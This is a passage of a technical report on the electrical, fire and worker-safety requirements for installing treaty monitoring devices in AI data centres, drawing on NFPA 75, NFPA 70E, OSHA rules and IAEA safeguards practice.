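A panel's mark describes the panel as it left the factory, so adding an unlisted sensor does not make the mark false. But nobody then has evidence that the modified panel is safe, and the AHJ can refuse it or ask for a field evaluation of the whole panel. SLAC's rule that a modified product needs a fresh evaluation would lead to the same result. A $200 sensor could therefore leave the operator with a much larger bill for the panel.

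Three designs avoid the problem. For a new data centre, the panel's maker can fit the monitoring party's sensors at the factory and include them in the panel's listing. In an existing building, electricians can put the sensors in a separate listed metering cabinet that the cables pass through after leaving the panel. The monitoring party can also use the host's existing meters after checking them against its own instrument. This third option costs least, but the host could alter the readings after the check.

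### The eight-rack enclosure: water, gas and smoke

MIRI gives an area of 68 m² for its sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, but no dimensions. The calculations below assume a box 5.4 m long, 3.6 m wide and 2.7 m high, which has that area across its roof and four walls and a volume of 52.5 m³. They also assume that each rack draws 130 kW and that water carries away 90% of the heat, which leaves 104 kW from the eight racks for the air.

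The 2024 edition has detailed rules for aisle containment, the panels that keep hot and cold air apart. MIRI's enclosure has a different purpose but affects sprinklers and smoke in the same way, so an authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) would probably apply those rules to it.

The steel roof blocks water from the ceiling sprinklers, so NFPA 75 requires the operator to modify the sprinklers unless the panels open automatically when a smoke detector reacts. Such panels would be a problem for the monitoring party, because anyone with a smoke canister could remove the shield. It is better to put sprinklers under the roof. The common limit for this type of risk is about 12 m² per sprinkler, so the 19.4 m² floor area needs at least two, and the tall racks may require more. The pipe makes another path for sound and electrical signals, so the operator should use a preaction system, which keeps the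 pipe free of water until a detector opens a valve. The sprinklers also need a high temperature rating, because hot aisles have reached 66°C after a cooling failure and a common type of sprinkler opens at 68°C.

Gas released only inside the enclosure would blow away before it put out a fire. Removing 104 kW with a 15°C rise in air temperature takes about 5.8 m³ of air per second, which replaces all the air in the enclosure every nine seconds. If the operator fills the whole room with gas, the same airflow carries it into the racks, provided the ducts stay open and the air returns to the room instead of leaving the building. NFPA 75 requires the air system to shut down if it would otherwise exhaust the gas. An installer should show that the gas reaches a high enough concentration inside the enclosure before anyone relies on the system.

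Fast air also dilutes smoke. The air in the enclosure changes nearly 400 times an hour, and the notes to NFPA 75 class any rate above 30 as high. For early warning at such rates, the notes recommend very sensitive detectors in the exhaust air, each covering no more than about 9.3 m², so this enclosure would need three. Detectors on a return-air opening may cover only 0.4 m² each, so a 2 m² exhaust opening would need five, or two if the committee accepts Macaulay's proposal to raise the limit to 1.4 m².

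Air-sampling detectors suit the enclosure best because they draw air through narrow tubes and their electronics can stay outside. Each tube makes a hole in the shield, but a metal tube 20 mm across does not carry radio waves below about 8.8 GHz, so the hole weakens the shielding very little.

### The eight-rack enclosure: people, air and heat

People will work inside the enclosure, so it needs an exit that opens from within without a key, even when the monitoring party has sealed the door. A seal that tears when the door opens lets people out and shows the monitoring party that the door was opened, whereas a padlock would block the exit. Technicians also need enough space in front of the rack doors to pull out servers, and the dimensions above leave room for only one good aisle. Before ordering any steel, the operator should mark out the enclosure on the floor and remove a server from a real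 rack.

The enclosure raises several smaller problems that the parties can solve without weakening the monitoring.

| Feature | Relevant rule | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| The roof blocks the room's lights | Emergency lighting in computer areas | Battery-backed lights inside the box |
| Cooling water falls through open air in a plastic tank | Alarm for loss of coolant; proposed leak detection | A level sensor, a drip tray and regular checks of the coolant, since evaporation concentrates any antifreeze |
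| Tap cables pass through a fire wall | A listed seal in the hole, rated for at least one hour | A seal that electricians can reopen and both parties can photograph |
| Inspectors want a desk near the racks | No full-time occupation, metal desks and closed cabinets for papers | A desk outside the server hall |

The two right-angle bends that MIRI wants in each air duct resist the flow. If the ducts have square corners and no guide vanes, the two bends would cause a pressure drop of about 12 pascals with a total opening of 2 m², which fans can easily overcome. With an opening of 0.5 m², the drop would be 16 times as large, about 190 pascals, and the server fans might not keep up. Wide ducts solve the problem but take up floor space. The metal mesh that MIRI suggests for the openings adds resistance and collects dust, so the operator needs a way to clean it.

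The power filters add heat in a smaller space. MIRI gives no figure for their losses. If a filter wastes 0.5% of the power that passes through it, a 130 kW rack loses:

130,000 W × 0.005 = 650 W

At a 0.5% loss, the eight racks together lose 5.2 kW, which needs only about 5% more cooling air. A loss of 0.2% would mean 260 W per rack, and 1% would mean 1,300 W. At a site with a hundred such groups of eight racks, a 0.5% loss wastes 520 kW, enough to run four more racks.

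The main difficulty is how hot each filter gets. With one filter on each of a rack's eight power cables, each filter gives off about 81 W. A sealed box with 0.4 m² of surface, losing 10 W per square metre for each degree above the surrounding air, would run about 20°C hotter than that air. In a hot aisle at 38°C, its surface would reach about 58°C.

The filters get much hotter if a power supply fails. If four of the rack's cables come from one supply and four from another, losing one supply doubles the current in each remaining cable and quadruples the resistive loss, to 325 W per filter. The filter's surface would then be about 80°C hotter than the air. The parties should therefore specify each filter for the current it carries after a failure, and mount it in moving air with a metal case or cooling fins. This also works with clear resin, but only if the resin covers just the electronics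 and leaves the hot parts against metal.

### The eight-rack enclosure: emergency power-off and bonding

NFPA 75 requires an approved way to cut the power to all electronic equipment in a room, or in a defined zone of it, and a similar way to stop the air system. The usual method is a shutdown control that firefighters can reach easily. Staff can use an approved procedure instead if qualified people are always available and the room has suitable smoke detection, fire protection and cabling.

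The monitoring devices must shut down with everything else. If the monitoring party supplied its jammers from a separate circuit to prevent tampering, a firefighter could press the shut-off button and still face live equipment. Power sources of 750 volt-amperes or less that are part of the equipment are exempt, so a tap's small internal battery may keep running. The tap could then record when the power went off, so the monitoring party would know when the gap in monitoring began.

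The enclosure should share the shutdown zone of the room around it. A separate zone would keep a fault in the enclosure from stopping the rest of the hall, but each zone needs an approved way to confine fire and smoke, and thin steel with large air openings does not provide one. The filters should go after the disconnect, where the shutdown control isolates them.

The conflict over MIRI's plan to keep the racks and the enclosure electrically separate is easier to solve than it looks. Article 645 requires an earth conductor in the supply to every rack, and these conductors meet at the panel, so the racks already have a metal path to one another. MIRI also wants to earth the coolant pipes to the enclosure, and the pipes lead to the racks. Bonding the enclosure adds one more branch to a network that the monitoring party must watch anyway.

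An unbonded enclosure would be dangerous, partly because of the filters. A filter typically has capacitors between the live conductors and earth. A 1 microfarad capacitor on a 277 V conductor passes about 104 mA at 60 Hz, more than 20 times the class 2 limit for shock. These currents largely cancel in a balanced three-phase filter, but not if one phase fails. A good earth connection carries the current away safely. Without it, a worker who touched the filter's case could become the path to earth.

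The revised design bonds the enclosure at one point, with a short, thick conductor that both parties can see. The monitoring party can clamp a sensor and a noise source around this conductor without cutting it, so the safety path stays intact. Flexible straps should connect the doors to the walls. If the room has a signal reference grid, each eight-rack unit can have its own section of grid, bonded at the same point. The authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) should have no objection, and the monitoring party would have fewer paths to watch.

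### Jammers, firefighters' radios and radio law

Where a building needs equipment to strengthen firefighters' radio signals, the 2024 edition of NFPA 75 requires an installation that minimises interference with the computers. MIRI's jammers would interfere with the firefighters' radios instead, preventing a firefighter inside the enclosure from calling for help. The steel walls would weaken the signal even with the jammers off.

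A smoke alarm, a shutdown or an open door should therefore switch the jammers off automatically, and so should a broken control wire. A wired emergency phone inside the box would help when the walls block the radio. How much data could leak while the jammers are off depends on what the host has hidden. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips leaked 300,000 bits per second at very short range. At that rate, 22.5 megabytes would leak during a ten-minute alarm, about one three-thousandth of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters. A hidden transmitter sending a gigabit per second through an open door would leak 75 gigabytes in the same time, more than the whole model. The monitoring party will want to inspect the racks after each alarm.

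No design change resolves the legal problem. US law generally prohibits private companies from operating radio jammers, and keeping the signal on private property is not normally a defence. Federal agencies have more freedom, so a jammer might be legal at a government laboratory but illegal at a commercial data centre nearby. MIRI suggests that the shielding may help with the law but does not address the question in its design. Shielding makes harmful interference less likely, but it does not make an illegal jammer legal.

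The parties could leave out the jammers and rely on better shielding, but this gives weaker protection. MIRI calculates that limiting a 1 GHz band to one kilobit per second requires a signal about 62 decibels below the noise, and without a jammer only natural noise remains. MIRI says some secure enclosures weaken signals by 100 decibels. Ignoring losses over distance, even these would meet the target only if the transmitter's power were no more than about 25 billionths of a watt. A Wi-Fi device may transmit a tenth of a watt. An enclosure with large air ducts would weaken signals less.

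A commercial site in the United States would therefore need a new law, or a clear ruling that the government may operate the jammers there. Until then, the operator should leave the jammers out of the permit application, and the monitoring party should search the racks more thoroughly for hidden transmitters.

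## Installing and servicing devices near live conductors

An electrician fitting a sensor may have their hands a few centimetres from live metal, and approval of the sensor and its location does not protect them. In the United States, OSHA's regulations and NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for electrical safety in the workplace, govern how people do this work. NFPA 70E does not determine whether the sensor is an acceptable product. An operator whose staff work on live parts without good reason cannot use a laboratory's mark on the sensor as a defence.

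### OSHA's rule and NFPA 70E

The binding rule, *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to switch off live parts before anyone works on or near them, unless they can show that doing so adds hazards or is infeasible because of the equipment's design or operational limits. NFPA 70E gives the practical detail. NFPA first developed it at OSHA's request, according to ANSI's catalogue page, *NFPA 70E®, Standard for Electrical Safety in the Workplace®*. OSHA cannot penalise an employer just for departing from NFPA 70E, but it can use the standard as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

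NFPA 70E is binding at Department of Energy sites because a federal worker-safety regulation names it. EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, explains in *Adoption of NFPA 70E® 2024 in place of NFPA 70E® 2021* that the regulation specifies the 2015 edition. Contractors may use a later edition if it protects workers at least as well and the department has approved it as part of their safety programme.

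The 2027 edition is current. It passed in April 2026 without a major challenge, according to Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update*, and ANSI lists it as the most recent. But a private operator's staff follow the edition in the operator's written safety programme, so the parties should ask for that programme at each site.

The main changes that affect monitoring devices are:

- *A second person.* When live work needs a permit and protective equipment against shock or arc flash, at least one more person must be present, according to Phillips (2026), in *Changes to Article 130*.
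- *Tests for current.* If a voltage test alone cannot show that a circuit is dead, the electrician must use another test as well. Phillips (2026), in *2027 NFPA 70E Update*, gives the wiring of current sensors as an example.
- *Protective equipment.* A supplier's simple declaration that its gloves or clothing meet the standard no longer counts, except for items marked before the edition took effect. Inspectors who bring their own equipment may have to borrow the operator's.
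- *Direct current and stored energy.* The edition has separate articles on direct-current hazards, batteries and one type of capacitor, as Rice, in *NFPA 70E 2027*, reports for the safety-equipment maker Grace Technologies.

NFPA 70E is also used outside the United States. In NFPA (2025), a task group advised against adding an American regulation to the text because it could confuse users in other countries. A treaty could therefore adopt the standard as a common minimum for sites in several countries, with local law taking priority.

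### Shock, arc flash and safe distances

A person can get a shock by touching a live part or by coming close enough for current to jump the gap. An *arc flash* can burn someone standing a metre away with heat and molten metal. It can start when a dropped spanner or a loose sensor bridges two busbars, and current then flows through the air between them and heats it enough to vaporise copper.

Engineers measure the heat as *incident energy*, the energy that reaches each square centimetre of a surface at a given distance from the arc. About 1.2 calories per square centimetre (cal/cm²) can cause a second-degree burn on bare skin. Incident energy rises in proportion to how long the arc lasts, so a slow circuit breaker makes a panel far more dangerous.

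NFPA 70E uses three distances. The first two figures are for fixed, bare parts in a 480 V alternating-current panel:

- The *limited approach boundary* is about 1 m away. Unqualified people must stay outside it unless a qualified person escorts them.
- The *restricted approach boundary* is 0.3 m away. Only qualified people may go closer, with protection against shock. In the thin air above 900 m, the operator has to consider a larger distance.
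- The *arc-flash boundary* is the distance at which incident energy drops to 1.2 cal/cm². It depends on the supply and the breaker, so it varies from panel to panel.

Where a city has adopted the 2026 National Electrical Code, a label on the panel should give the voltage, the arc-flash boundary, the date, and either the incident energy or the category of protective equipment, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025). The operator should check that nobody has changed the supply or the breaker settings since that date.

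Most network taps do not require these precautions. NFPA 70E allows normal operation of equipment that is in good condition, with its doors closed and covers in place, so a technician can plug in a tap's power adapter without a permit. The precautions matter for current sensors, power-line filters and anything that electricians wire directly into a panel.

### Deciding whether the circuit can go off

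An electrician can fit a sensor around a cable with the power off, so live work is hard to justify. Southern Utah University's *Working On or Near Energized Circuits* lists cases in which switching off the power would add hazards, such as by stopping life-support equipment, emergency alarms or the ventilation of a hazardous area. Switching off a row of AI servers would rarely have such effects.

The operator could argue instead that an outage is infeasible. In a letter reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA accepted this argument for a 110 V control circuit but added that it judges each case separately. Comparing a months-long training run to an industrial process that cannot stop halfway would be a weak argument, because training software normally saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point. The outage would cost money, but that cost does not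 count as a hazard.

The monitoring party may also object to an outage because the gap in readings could hide cheating. This does not justify live work either. The treaty should allow planned outages with notice, and the parties can compare the servers' activity before and after each one.

If live work is still unavoidable, the operator needs an *energized electrical work permit*. The permit describes the circuit and the task and explains why the power must stay on. It also records the shock and arc-flash assessments, the protective equipment, the method of keeping other people away and the safety briefing. A manager with the authority to accept the risk signs it. This manager has to work for the operator, because the monitoring party has no authority over the operator's staff.

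To protect against shock, the electrician wears rubber insulating gloves rated for the voltage, with protectors over them. To protect against the arc, they need face and hearing protection and flame-resistant clothing with a sufficient *arc rating*, the incident energy it can withstand. According to the trade magazine ISHN, OSHA's rules for live work also require workers to use non-conductive ladders and tools and to remove metal jewellery and other conductive items.

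### Locking out and testing

For an outage, the qualified electrician makes the circuit safe in this order:

1. Find every source that could feed the circuit, including generators, batteries and second supplies.
2. Reduce the load, open the disconnecting switch or breaker for each source, and check that it has opened.
3. Discharge capacitors and release any other stored energy.
4. Put a personal lock and tag on each switch, so that nobody can close it.
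5. Test for voltage between each pair of conductors and between each conductor and earth. Check the tester on a known live source before and after.
6. Connect the conductors temporarily to earth if another circuit could induce a voltage in them.

Everyone has to treat the conductors as live until the test for voltage is complete, so the electrician doing the test still needs protective equipment. Since the 2024 edition of NFPA 70E, electricians must test wherever people will work. The committee wanted to stop them from testing only at the upstream switch, according to e-Hazard's *What Changes Were Adopted by NFPA 70E in 2024?*. If someone has locked the wrong breaker, a test at that breaker finds no voltage while the panel in the next room is still live.

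A lockout tag and a treaty inspector's seal can look alike, since both are single-use fasteners with writing on them. They should have different colours and shapes. An electrician could mistake a seal for a lockout tag and assume that a live circuit is safe, or mistake a lockout tag for a seal and close a breaker while a colleague is working on the circuit.

### Operators, contractors and inspectors

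Under NFPA 70E, the operator is the *host employer*, because it is in charge of the site, and an outside firm that works there is a *contract employer*. The operator must tell the contractor about known hazards that the contractor's staff might not recognise, and provide the information they need to assess the risks, such as fault currents and breaker settings. The contractor must pass this information on to its staff, see that they follow the rules, and tell the operator about hazards that its work creates or uncovers. If the operator sees the contractor's staff breaking a safety rule, it must tell the contractor. OSHA's lockout regulation also requires each employer to inform the other of its lockout procedures.

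A foreign inspectorate is neither an ordinary contractor nor a visitor, so the treaty should give the monitoring party the duties of a contract employer, even if its inspectors never touch a cable. The operator may regard a full electrical diagram as sensitive because it shows how much power each part of the site can draw, but the inspectors need only the figures for the panel in front of them.

Under NFPA 70E, as under IEC 62368-1, an inspector's status depends on training. A *qualified person* knows how the particular equipment works, or knows a particular work method, and has learned to recognise and avoid the hazards involved. According to Phillips, the 2027 edition restores wording under which a person may be qualified for some tasks but not others. An inspector who designed a sensor may be qualified to service it but not to work in an open 480 V panel, and the operator's electrician,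 who may be qualified for that panel, may not be qualified to service a sensor they have never seen inside.

A trainee who has shown they can do a specific task safely counts as qualified for that task while a qualified person directly supervises them. An operator could train inspectors this way, but the inspectors would then depend on the rival state's electrician for their safety. A contractor from a third country could supervise instead. NFPA 70E also requires the employer to check at least once a year that each employee works safely, so the monitoring party should bring records of these checks for any inspector who will do electrical work.

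During live work, one qualified person from the operator or its contractor should control the area. Inspectors can watch from outside the boundaries or through a camera, and they should be able to ask for the work to stop. An inspector could serve as the second person under the 2027 rule. Brainfiller's *2027 NFPA 70E*, from a training company that Phillips founded, explains that this person need not be an electrician but must have training in first aid, resuscitation, emergency response and how to free someone from a live part. The operator should still supply its own second person, because an inspector who is watching for cheating may be slow to notice that the electrician is in trouble.

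If the treaty forbids the host's electricians to touch a sealed device, the parties can divide the work at a connector with no exposed live parts, so that electricians do all the work on the panel side and inspectors do the rest. This does not work for a sealed sensor ring, which has to go around the cable inside the panel. Either the treaty lets an electrician fit the closed ring while the inspectors watch, or the inspectors fit it themselves. Unqualified inspectors can do that only during an outage, after a qualified electrician has locked out the supply and proved the panel dead.

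### A worked example: current sensors in a 480 V panel

Suppose the monitoring party wants a sensor ring around each of the three cables that feed a 400 A panel. The panel's maker or a laboratory has already accepted the sensors for use inside it. A 1,000 kVA transformer with an impedance of 5.75% supplies the panel at 480 V. Its full-load current is about 1,203 A, so a short circuit at its terminals would draw:

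1,203 A ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 20,900 A

The cable to the panel might reduce this to 20,000 A. At 415 V, the same transformer would deliver about 24,200 A at its terminals.

The rings go on the incoming side of the panel's main breaker, which therefore cannot stop an arc there. The feeder breaker in the upstream switchboard has to stop it. Suppose the feeder breaker clears the fault in 0.03 seconds, about two cycles of the supply.

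A table in NFPA 70E assigns a category of protective equipment to common situations. For a 480 V panel with a fault current of up to 25,000 A, a clearing time of up to 0.03 seconds and a working distance of 455 mm, the table gives an arc-flash boundary of 0.9 m and Category 2, which requires clothing with an arc rating of at least 8 cal/cm². Both the 480 V and the 415 V panels qualify. The limited approach boundary is slightly larger than the arc-flash boundary, so inspectors and the second person must stay outside the limited approach boundary.

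Engineers often delay a feeder breaker deliberately so that smaller breakers can trip first. If this one takes 0.3 seconds, the table no longer applies and an engineer has to calculate the energy. The usual method is IEEE 1584. Its 2002 equations are simple enough for a rough check by hand, although the 2018 edition has replaced them. They predict an arc current of about 11,900 A and this incident energy *E*, in cal/cm², after *t* seconds:

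E = 1.5 × 3.31 × (t ÷ 0.2) × (610 ÷ 455)^1.641

Here 3.31 is the energy 610 mm from an arc that lasts 0.2 seconds. The factor of 1.5 corrects for low-voltage equipment, and the last term adjusts for the electrician being closer than 610 mm.

| Clearing time | Incident energy at 455 mm | Arc-flash boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 1.2 cal/cm² | 0.46 m |
| 0.1 s | 4.0 cal/cm² | 0.95 m |
| 0.3 s | 12 cal/cm² | 1.9 m |

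At 0.3 seconds the Category 2 clothing is no longer enough. Many large breakers have a maintenance setting that removes the delay while people are working. At 0.03 seconds the NFPA 70E table is more cautious than the calculation, and an employer must use one method or the other for each piece of equipment. The 2018 equations account for the direction the conductors point and can give higher results, so a real job needs a study that uses them.

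An 800 V direct-current rack needs its own calculation too, because the direct-current categories in the 2024 edition stop at 600 V.

The times in the next table are planning estimates.

| | Live | Planned outage |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Live-work permit, with a justification the operator probably lacks | Lockout procedure |
| Time in Category 2 equipment | About 45 minutes | About 10 minutes, until the test is complete |
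| Second person | Compulsory under the 2027 edition | Sensible during the test |
| Inspectors' view | From more than 1 m away | At the panel, after the test |
| Loss of power | None if nothing goes wrong | About two hours |
| Worst likely result | Severe burns and a destroyed panel | A slow restart or a sensor that faces the wrong way |

The outage is the better choice, even for the monitoring party, because its inspectors can examine each ring closely and photograph it in place. At 80% load, a 400 A panel delivers about 266 kW, roughly the draw of two 130 kW racks. If those racks have a second supply that can carry their full load, they can keep running. Otherwise, the operator loses two racks for two hours. A site with 800 such racks might have 400 panels like this, so the parties should fit sensors during maintenance the operator has already planned.

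The electricians must lock open the feeder breaker in the switchboard, because opening the panel's own main breaker would shut down the servers but leave the cables inside the rings live.

### Current transformers with an open secondary

Many sensor rings are current transformers. The cable through the ring acts as a single turn, the *primary*, and a coil wound around the ring is the *secondary*. A 400:5 ring has 80 turns in its coil, so 400 A in the cable produces 5 A in the coil and meter. If the meter and its wires have a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the voltage across them is only half a volt.

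The current in the coil cancels most of the magnetism that the cable creates in the ring's iron core. If someone unplugs the meter while the cable is carrying current, the cancelling stops and the cable's full current magnetises the core. The voltage across the open wires can then jump to hundreds of volts, or thousands on a large transformer. This voltage can kill the person holding the plug, or break down the insulation and start a fire.

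A voltage tester can also mislead an electrician checking a working secondary, because it shows almost no voltage even when the circuit carries a hazardous current. The 2027 edition therefore requires additional testing and gives a test for current as an example.

The simplest solution is to avoid 5 A secondaries. Some rings have a built-in resistor and output about a third of a volt at full load, and a technician can safely unplug them as long as the resistor is intact. Another option is the Rogowski coil, which has no iron core, so the cable cannot build up this dangerous voltage in it.

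If the parties do need 5 A rings, the wires should pass through a terminal block with a shorting link. An electrician closes the link before unplugging the meter, which gives the current another path, and opens it only after reconnecting. The block has to be outside the sealed meter so that the electrician can replace the meter safely without breaking the seal. But a host could close the link to make a busy circuit appear idle. A transparent, sealed cover over the block would show if someone had used the link, and the monitoring party could compare the readings with another meter upstream.

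### Servicing a sealed device

The operator's electricians will sometimes need to work on a cable or a rack next to a sealed device. They can do so without breaking the seal only if the maker has put everything they need for isolation and testing on the outside.

A tap with an external adapter is easy to service safely because the technician can unplug the adapter and keep the plug within reach. OSHA's lockout regulation does not require a lock for cord-and-plug equipment if the technician has exclusive control of the plug. A small battery inside the tap may keep it running, but this does not endanger someone working outside the case, provided no voltage comes back out through the power connector. The maker should design the tap to prevent such backfeed, and a technician can check for it with a tester at the connector.

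A device with permanent mains wiring needs a lockable switch next to it and test points outside the seal, with covers that keep fingers away from live metal. Another option is a permanently mounted absence-of-voltage tester, which NFPA 70E accepts if a laboratory has listed it for the purpose and it tests the conductors at the point of work. An ordinary indicator lamp is not a substitute, because an unlit lamp may have failed.

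Filters are the hardest to isolate because power can arrive from either end. The electrician has to lock out the supply, make sure no battery in the rack can feed back through the filter, and then wait for the capacitors to discharge. A 1 microfarad capacitor between a 277 V conductor and earth can hold about 392 V after the supply goes off. With two 2-megohm resistors in parallel across it, the voltage falls below the 60 V limit for class 1 in about 1.9 seconds. If one resistor fails, this takes 3.8 seconds. If both fail, the charge can remain much longer, and nobody can inspect resistors sealed in resin. The filter therefore needs external test points on both sides and a label giving the waiting time.

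Spare filters can also be dangerous because their capacitors may hold a charge. A draft for the 2027 edition (NFPA, 2024) treats a loose capacitor without a shorting conductor as fully charged until a qualified person determines that it is safe. The maker should ship each spare with a shorting link that electricians can see and remove without opening the case.

If an electrician cannot prove a sealed device dead from the outside, nobody should work on its connections. The operator can switch off the supply upstream, prove the cable dead at an accessible point between that switch and the device, and check that the device is not feeding power back. Electricians then disconnect the whole unit with its seal intact and put it in a locked store, where both parties can open it together later.

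When inspectors service the inside of a device, each should put a personal lock on the switch beside the electricians' locks, so that the host cannot restore power while an inspector is working in the case. However, an inspector might fly home with the key and leave the rack without power. OSHA allows an employer to remove an absent worker's lock under a written procedure if the employer checks that the worker has left the site, makes reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensures that they know of the removal before they resume work there. The treaty should name a duty officer at the monitoring party whom the host can call at any hour about an absent inspector's lock.

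## How nuclear plants accept IAEA monitoring equipment

Nuclear power plants have dealt with the same problems of access, power supply and responsibility for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and some of its cameras and radiation monitors stay in a plant for years. The plant provides space and electricity, leaves the IAEA's sealed cabinets alone, and remains responsible for safety.

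### What the IAEA installs

The IAEA calls its checks *safeguards*, which have nothing to do with the protective safeguards in IEC 62368-1. They cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's Bulletin, and inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The IAEA describes its equipment in a 2014 guide for states and operators, *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities*:

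- *Seals* on containers and equipment cabinets. The commonest type is metal. Electronic seals record each opening and closing, so plant staff can keep using whatever they protect.
- *Cameras* that watch places such as the pool where a plant stores spent fuel.
- *Unattended radiation monitors*, such as a gate that records spent fuel on its way from the reactor to the pool.
- *Process sensors.* On a research reactor's cooling loop, flow and temperature sensors help the IAEA calculate the reactor's power and how much plutonium it has produced.
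- *Data links* to Vienna or a regional office. More than 280 systems had them in 2014.

The cooling-loop sensors are the closest parallel to power sensors in a data centre. In both cases inspectors use energy measurements to estimate what the host has produced.

The IAEA's electronics sit in 19-inch racks, the same width as server racks, in cabinets between half a metre and two metres high. The IAEA seals the cabinets and runs the sensor cables through conduits that reveal tampering. A remote system typically sends 20 to 25 megabytes a day in about half an hour, which needs only around 110 kilobits per second.

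If a monitoring system loses data, inspectors may have to measure a plant's nuclear material again, at great cost to everyone. The IAEA therefore duplicates sensors, fits backup batteries to each data collection module and puts an uninterruptible power supply in each cabinet. The components typically run for more than 150 months between failures. If they averaged exactly 150 months, about 8% would fail each year. At that rate, the 200 taps in the earlier example would need 16 replacements a year, and a large site's 6,400 power-line filters would need 512.

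### The legal basis

The IAEA installs equipment under an agreement with the state, not with the plant. The template for non-nuclear-weapon states is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, and several of its paragraphs affect equipment.

| Paragraph | Provision | Effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safeguards must avoid undue interference with facilities and be consistent with safe, prudent management | A plant can object to a location that would disrupt its work |
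| 15 | Each side pays its own costs; the IAEA refunds extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to do so beforehand | The parties should settle who pays before work starts |
| 17 | International law governs claims between the state and the IAEA for non-nuclear damage | A fire that started in an IAEA cabinet could lead to a claim of this kind |
| 44 | The state tells the IAEA which health and safety procedures to follow at the facility | Site rules apply to IAEA inspectors |
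| 75 | The IAEA may install equipment or apply seals if the parties have agreed to this in the Subsidiary Arrangements | The state has a say over each installation |
| 87 | Inspectors must avoid affecting a facility's safety, and may not operate it or direct its staff | Plant staff operate the switches |
| 88 | The state helps inspectors obtain local services and equipment | The IAEA can ask for help with electricians or cables |

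The state and the IAEA separately negotiate the *Subsidiary Arrangements* in paragraph 75, which set out detailed procedures. They should make every effort to bring these procedures into force within 90 days of the main agreement, and can later change them without amending that agreement. An AI agreement would need the same flexibility, because monitoring devices will change faster than a treaty can.

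None of the ten headings in the published model for the general part covers equipment. Details for a particular plant go into a *Facility Attachment*, which the parties normally keep confidential. Treaty drafters therefore cannot copy a published clause on details such as which circuit breaker feeds an IAEA cabinet.

The IAEA's 2014 guide offers possible wording for a separate cooperation arrangement, under which the state pays for installing the IAEA's equipment and cables and for the electricity and communications they use. Data centres usually belong to private companies, so a state that accepted such a clause would have to decide whether to compensate the owners. The IAEA's general guidance for states, updated in 2016, says that states should also help with tasks such as fitting conduits and mounting brackets, and let equipment in free of duty. Customs officers who expect duty to be paid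 can delay inspections.

The nuclear template is also limited as a model for AI data centres because neither the United States nor China is used to accepting foreign monitoring equipment throughout a civilian industry. Both are nuclear-weapon states, so their safeguards agreements are voluntary and cover only facilities they have offered.

### Tests before deployment

Before using any equipment for safeguards, the IAEA tests it and authorises it for general use or for a particular application or type of facility. Unattended systems go through environmental tests during development and further tests at the IAEA before installation. According to the 2014 guide, TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, has certified all the IAEA's unattended monitoring and camera systems and the technicians who work on them.

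The guide's chapter on equipment does not give the test levels or name the safety standard behind the TÜV certificates. Nuclear operators can ask the IAEA for this information, but a city's electrical inspector needs the standard and edition in writing, so treaty devices should come with the test report. An American data centre could rely on the certificate only if the TÜV company that issued it was an NRTL recognised for the right standard.

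Certifying treaty technicians is also useful because it would give the operator a reason to take their training records seriously, though a certificate alone would not make them qualified persons under NFPA 70E.

### Survey, equipment data and the modification review

Suppose the IAEA wants to install two cameras above the spent-fuel pool of a working reactor and a radiation monitor inside the containment, the strong, nearly airtight structure around the reactor. The steps below combine IAEA guidance with ordinary plant engineering, and the calculations are illustrative.

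The process starts with a site survey. The operator tells the IAEA which electrical codes, earthquake requirements, product standards and certification rules apply, and describes any work that might block a camera or shield a sensor. The IAEA supplies the equipment's dimensions, weight, power needs and limits on temperature, humidity, light and radiation. The 2014 guide suggests recording the operating limits in one technical document, which can also specify how long a power cut can last before the operator must give notice. Cabinets need a cool, clean room with low radiation and enough space to open the front and rear doors.

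The operator then treats the installation as a modification to the plant. The draft revision of IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which the agency has sent to member states for comment, sets out what this should involve. IAEA safety standards normally bind a state only if it adopts them, but many national regulators base their rules on them.

Under the draft, the operator ranks each modification by its importance to safety, and people with suitable expertise evaluate it before it is carried out. The regulator must also approve it where national rules require this. The review has to consider the plant as it is at the time, including other temporary and permanent changes. If the design changes, the modification goes through the same review again. An IAEA cabinet that would be acceptable alone might therefore fail the review if the plant had already added other equipment to the same battery.

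The draft makes the operator responsible for outside organisations' work on site, and the operator cannot hand this responsibility to the IAEA. The operator must approve a written description of contracted work before it starts and check that the workers are qualified. Its purchasing rules must cover the qualification of first-of-a-kind components that could affect safety. Under the 2014 guide, the operator should also confirm that the IAEA's equipment will not compromise the plant's performance, safety or security.

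### Power, earthquakes, radio and fire

The IAEA asks for mains power with backup from diesel generators, batteries or both. This is often what the guide calls Class II power, which supports secondary safety systems. It keeps the cameras running during a power cut, but a fault in an IAEA cabinet could then disturb other equipment on the same supply, so the cabinet should have its own breaker or fuse, which has to trip before the one upstream. The reviewer also checks battery capacity, because a 300 W cabinet running for eight hours uses 2.4 kWh that the plant may already have allocated to something else.

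Some operators label the IAEA's cables, sockets and breaker boxes in English and the local language so maintenance staff do not switch them off by accident. Such labels would help in data centres too.

A cabinet that falls over in an earthquake can damage safety equipment nearby. A cabinet 2 m tall and 0.6 m deep, with its centre of gravity halfway up, would tip over under a steady sideways acceleration of 0.3 g. Floors high in a building can shake harder than the ground, so an engineer might design for 0.5 g. At that acceleration, the rear bolts of a 250 kg cabinet would have to resist a total pull of about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. Ordinary floor anchors can hold this, although a real review uses the plant's own earthquake data and considers vertical movement.

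The 2014 guide warns that magnetic interference from IAEA equipment might affect a reactor's safety systems, and that welding or circuit-breaker maintenance can disturb the IAEA's sensors. A 0.1 W wireless transmitter produces a field of about 1.7 volts per metre at one metre, and 10 volts per metre at 17 cm. If nearby control equipment has passed a test at 10 volts per metre, the plant should keep the transmitter well beyond 17 cm or use a cable.

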